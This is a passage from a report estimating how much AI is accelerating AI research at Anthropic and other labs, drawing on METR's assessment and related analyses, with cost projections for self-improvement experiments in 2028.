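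With these values, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

The evidence so far suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is an overestimate, and conclude that the loops are still below the threshold. But they also think the effect per point is rising, so the loops could pass it soon.

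The calculation helps organise the evidence but can't yet settle the question, because the conclusion depends heavily on r. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and one that the researchers list is tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research effort still tripling, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If effort grew tenfold a year and algorithms improved only threefold, the threshold would be 32%.

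Cunningham and colleagues also discuss one reason the loop might need ever larger experiments. There is evidence that many algorithmic improvements help much more at large scale than at small scale. If so, a laboratory can't find or confirm them on small, cheap models, however good its agents are. The training loops described earlier had the same difficulty in carrying a recipe from a small model to a large one.

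### How fast is Anthropic accelerating?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on a real laboratory. It is the source of the estimate, cited earlier, that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the data. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies.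 Most of the tasks have clear right answers, so the result may not extend to messier work.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and says much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way.

This result doesn't contradict the paper by Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues. Progress can speed up while a company adds staff and chips, even if it couldn't sustain itself without those additions.

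If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Experiments need compute as well as labour, and if the two matter equally with σ = 1, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, raises her guess to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

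A rise in research effort from 4 to 12 would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if it took fewer than about seven points of capability. But both figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how much AI helps them. The figures also describe how much faster staff work, which isn't the same as research effort because that also includes experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. If agents make researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to use more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is separate. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress with labour alone would take 3.5 times the labour, but doubling both labour and compute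 is enough. On his account, AI itself contributed less than half of the acceleration.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster because the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did, and that coding agents had little to do with it. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump in late 2025, and each company sped up once.

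These readings imply different costs. If agents caused most of the acceleration, a laboratory can go faster by spending more on tokens, which it gets at cost from its own models. If Tadepalli is right, it also has to keep adding chips. If the cause was a one-off change in training, as nostalgebraist suggests, we can infer little from it about the cost of the next doubling.

### Two scenarios for 2028

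The estimates below compare repeating today's experiments at the end of 2028 with keeping pace with the frontier.

Repeating the Darwin Gödel Machine's search with a model like GPT-5 mini would cost about $1,300 in tokens today. If the price of that level of ability falls tenfold a year, near the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the tokens would cost $13 in 2028. If it falls only threefold a year, they would cost about $145. The search also needs some 5,000 CPU-hours, judging by the processor time that the same system used in the Huxley-Gödel Machine comparison. At 5 cents each, these cost $250, and there is no reason to expect that price to fall as fast. If it stays the same, the total in 2028 would be $260 to $400. Two days of a researcher's time at $150 an hour would cost $2,400, several times as much as the tokens and CPU-hours combined.

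Training experiments should get cheaper more slowly. Of the $12,000 that Athanor's team of agents cost, up to $10,700 was GPU rent. If chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year, the same jobs would cost $6,300 in 2028. If rents stay the same and the group uses the same chips, the jobs would still cost $10,700. Better search methods, like those described earlier, could reduce either figure.

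To keep pace, experiments have to use the strongest model on sale and tasks that it can only partly do. For a scaffold loop, today's equivalent is running 2,850 tests of GPT-6 Astra on long tasks. If caching cuts Li and colleagues' estimate tenfold, to about $40 per test, the search would cost $113,000.

If tasks take four times as many rounds in 2028, a scaffold that keeps its history short would use about four times as many tokens per task, and one that resends its full history each round would use about sixteen times as many. Assuming a fourfold increase is fairly cautious, since METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks that models could do was doubling about every seven months, or growing elevenfold in two years. Changes in the price of the strongest model matter just as much.

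Suppose a loop trains 80 candidate models, each with a thousandth of the computation used in a frontier training run. If a frontier run costs $700 million today, as Grok 4's may have, the candidates would cost $56 million in total. If the cost of frontier runs keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found, 80 candidates at the same fraction would cost about $320 million in 2028.

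| | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeating today's experiments** | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's search, tokens and processors | $1,550 | $260 to $400 |
| Athanor's training search | $12,000 | $6,300 to $10,700 |
| **Keeping pace with the frontier** | | |
| Scaffold search, short history, top model's price falls tenfold in two years | $113,000 | $45,000 |
| Scaffold search, short history, top model's price unchanged | $113,000 | $450,000 |
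| Scaffold search, full history, top model's price unchanged | $113,000 | $1.8 million |
| Training search, 80 candidates | $56 million | $320 million |

Repeating an old experiment gets cheaper as prices fall, because the tasks and the required ability stay the same. A group at the frontier instead spends the savings on better models and longer tasks. The scaffold search will get cheaper only if the top model's price falls faster than its token use grows, and recent list prices give little reason to expect that. The training estimate depends mainly on how small a test model can be. If a test run one ten-thousandth the size of a frontier run were enough, the 2028 search would cost $32 million.

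Falling prices still let smaller groups afford frontier experiments after a delay. If the price of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold a year, a scaffold search that costs $1 million would cost $22,000 about 20 months later. If it falls threefold a year, the same drop would take about three and a half years.
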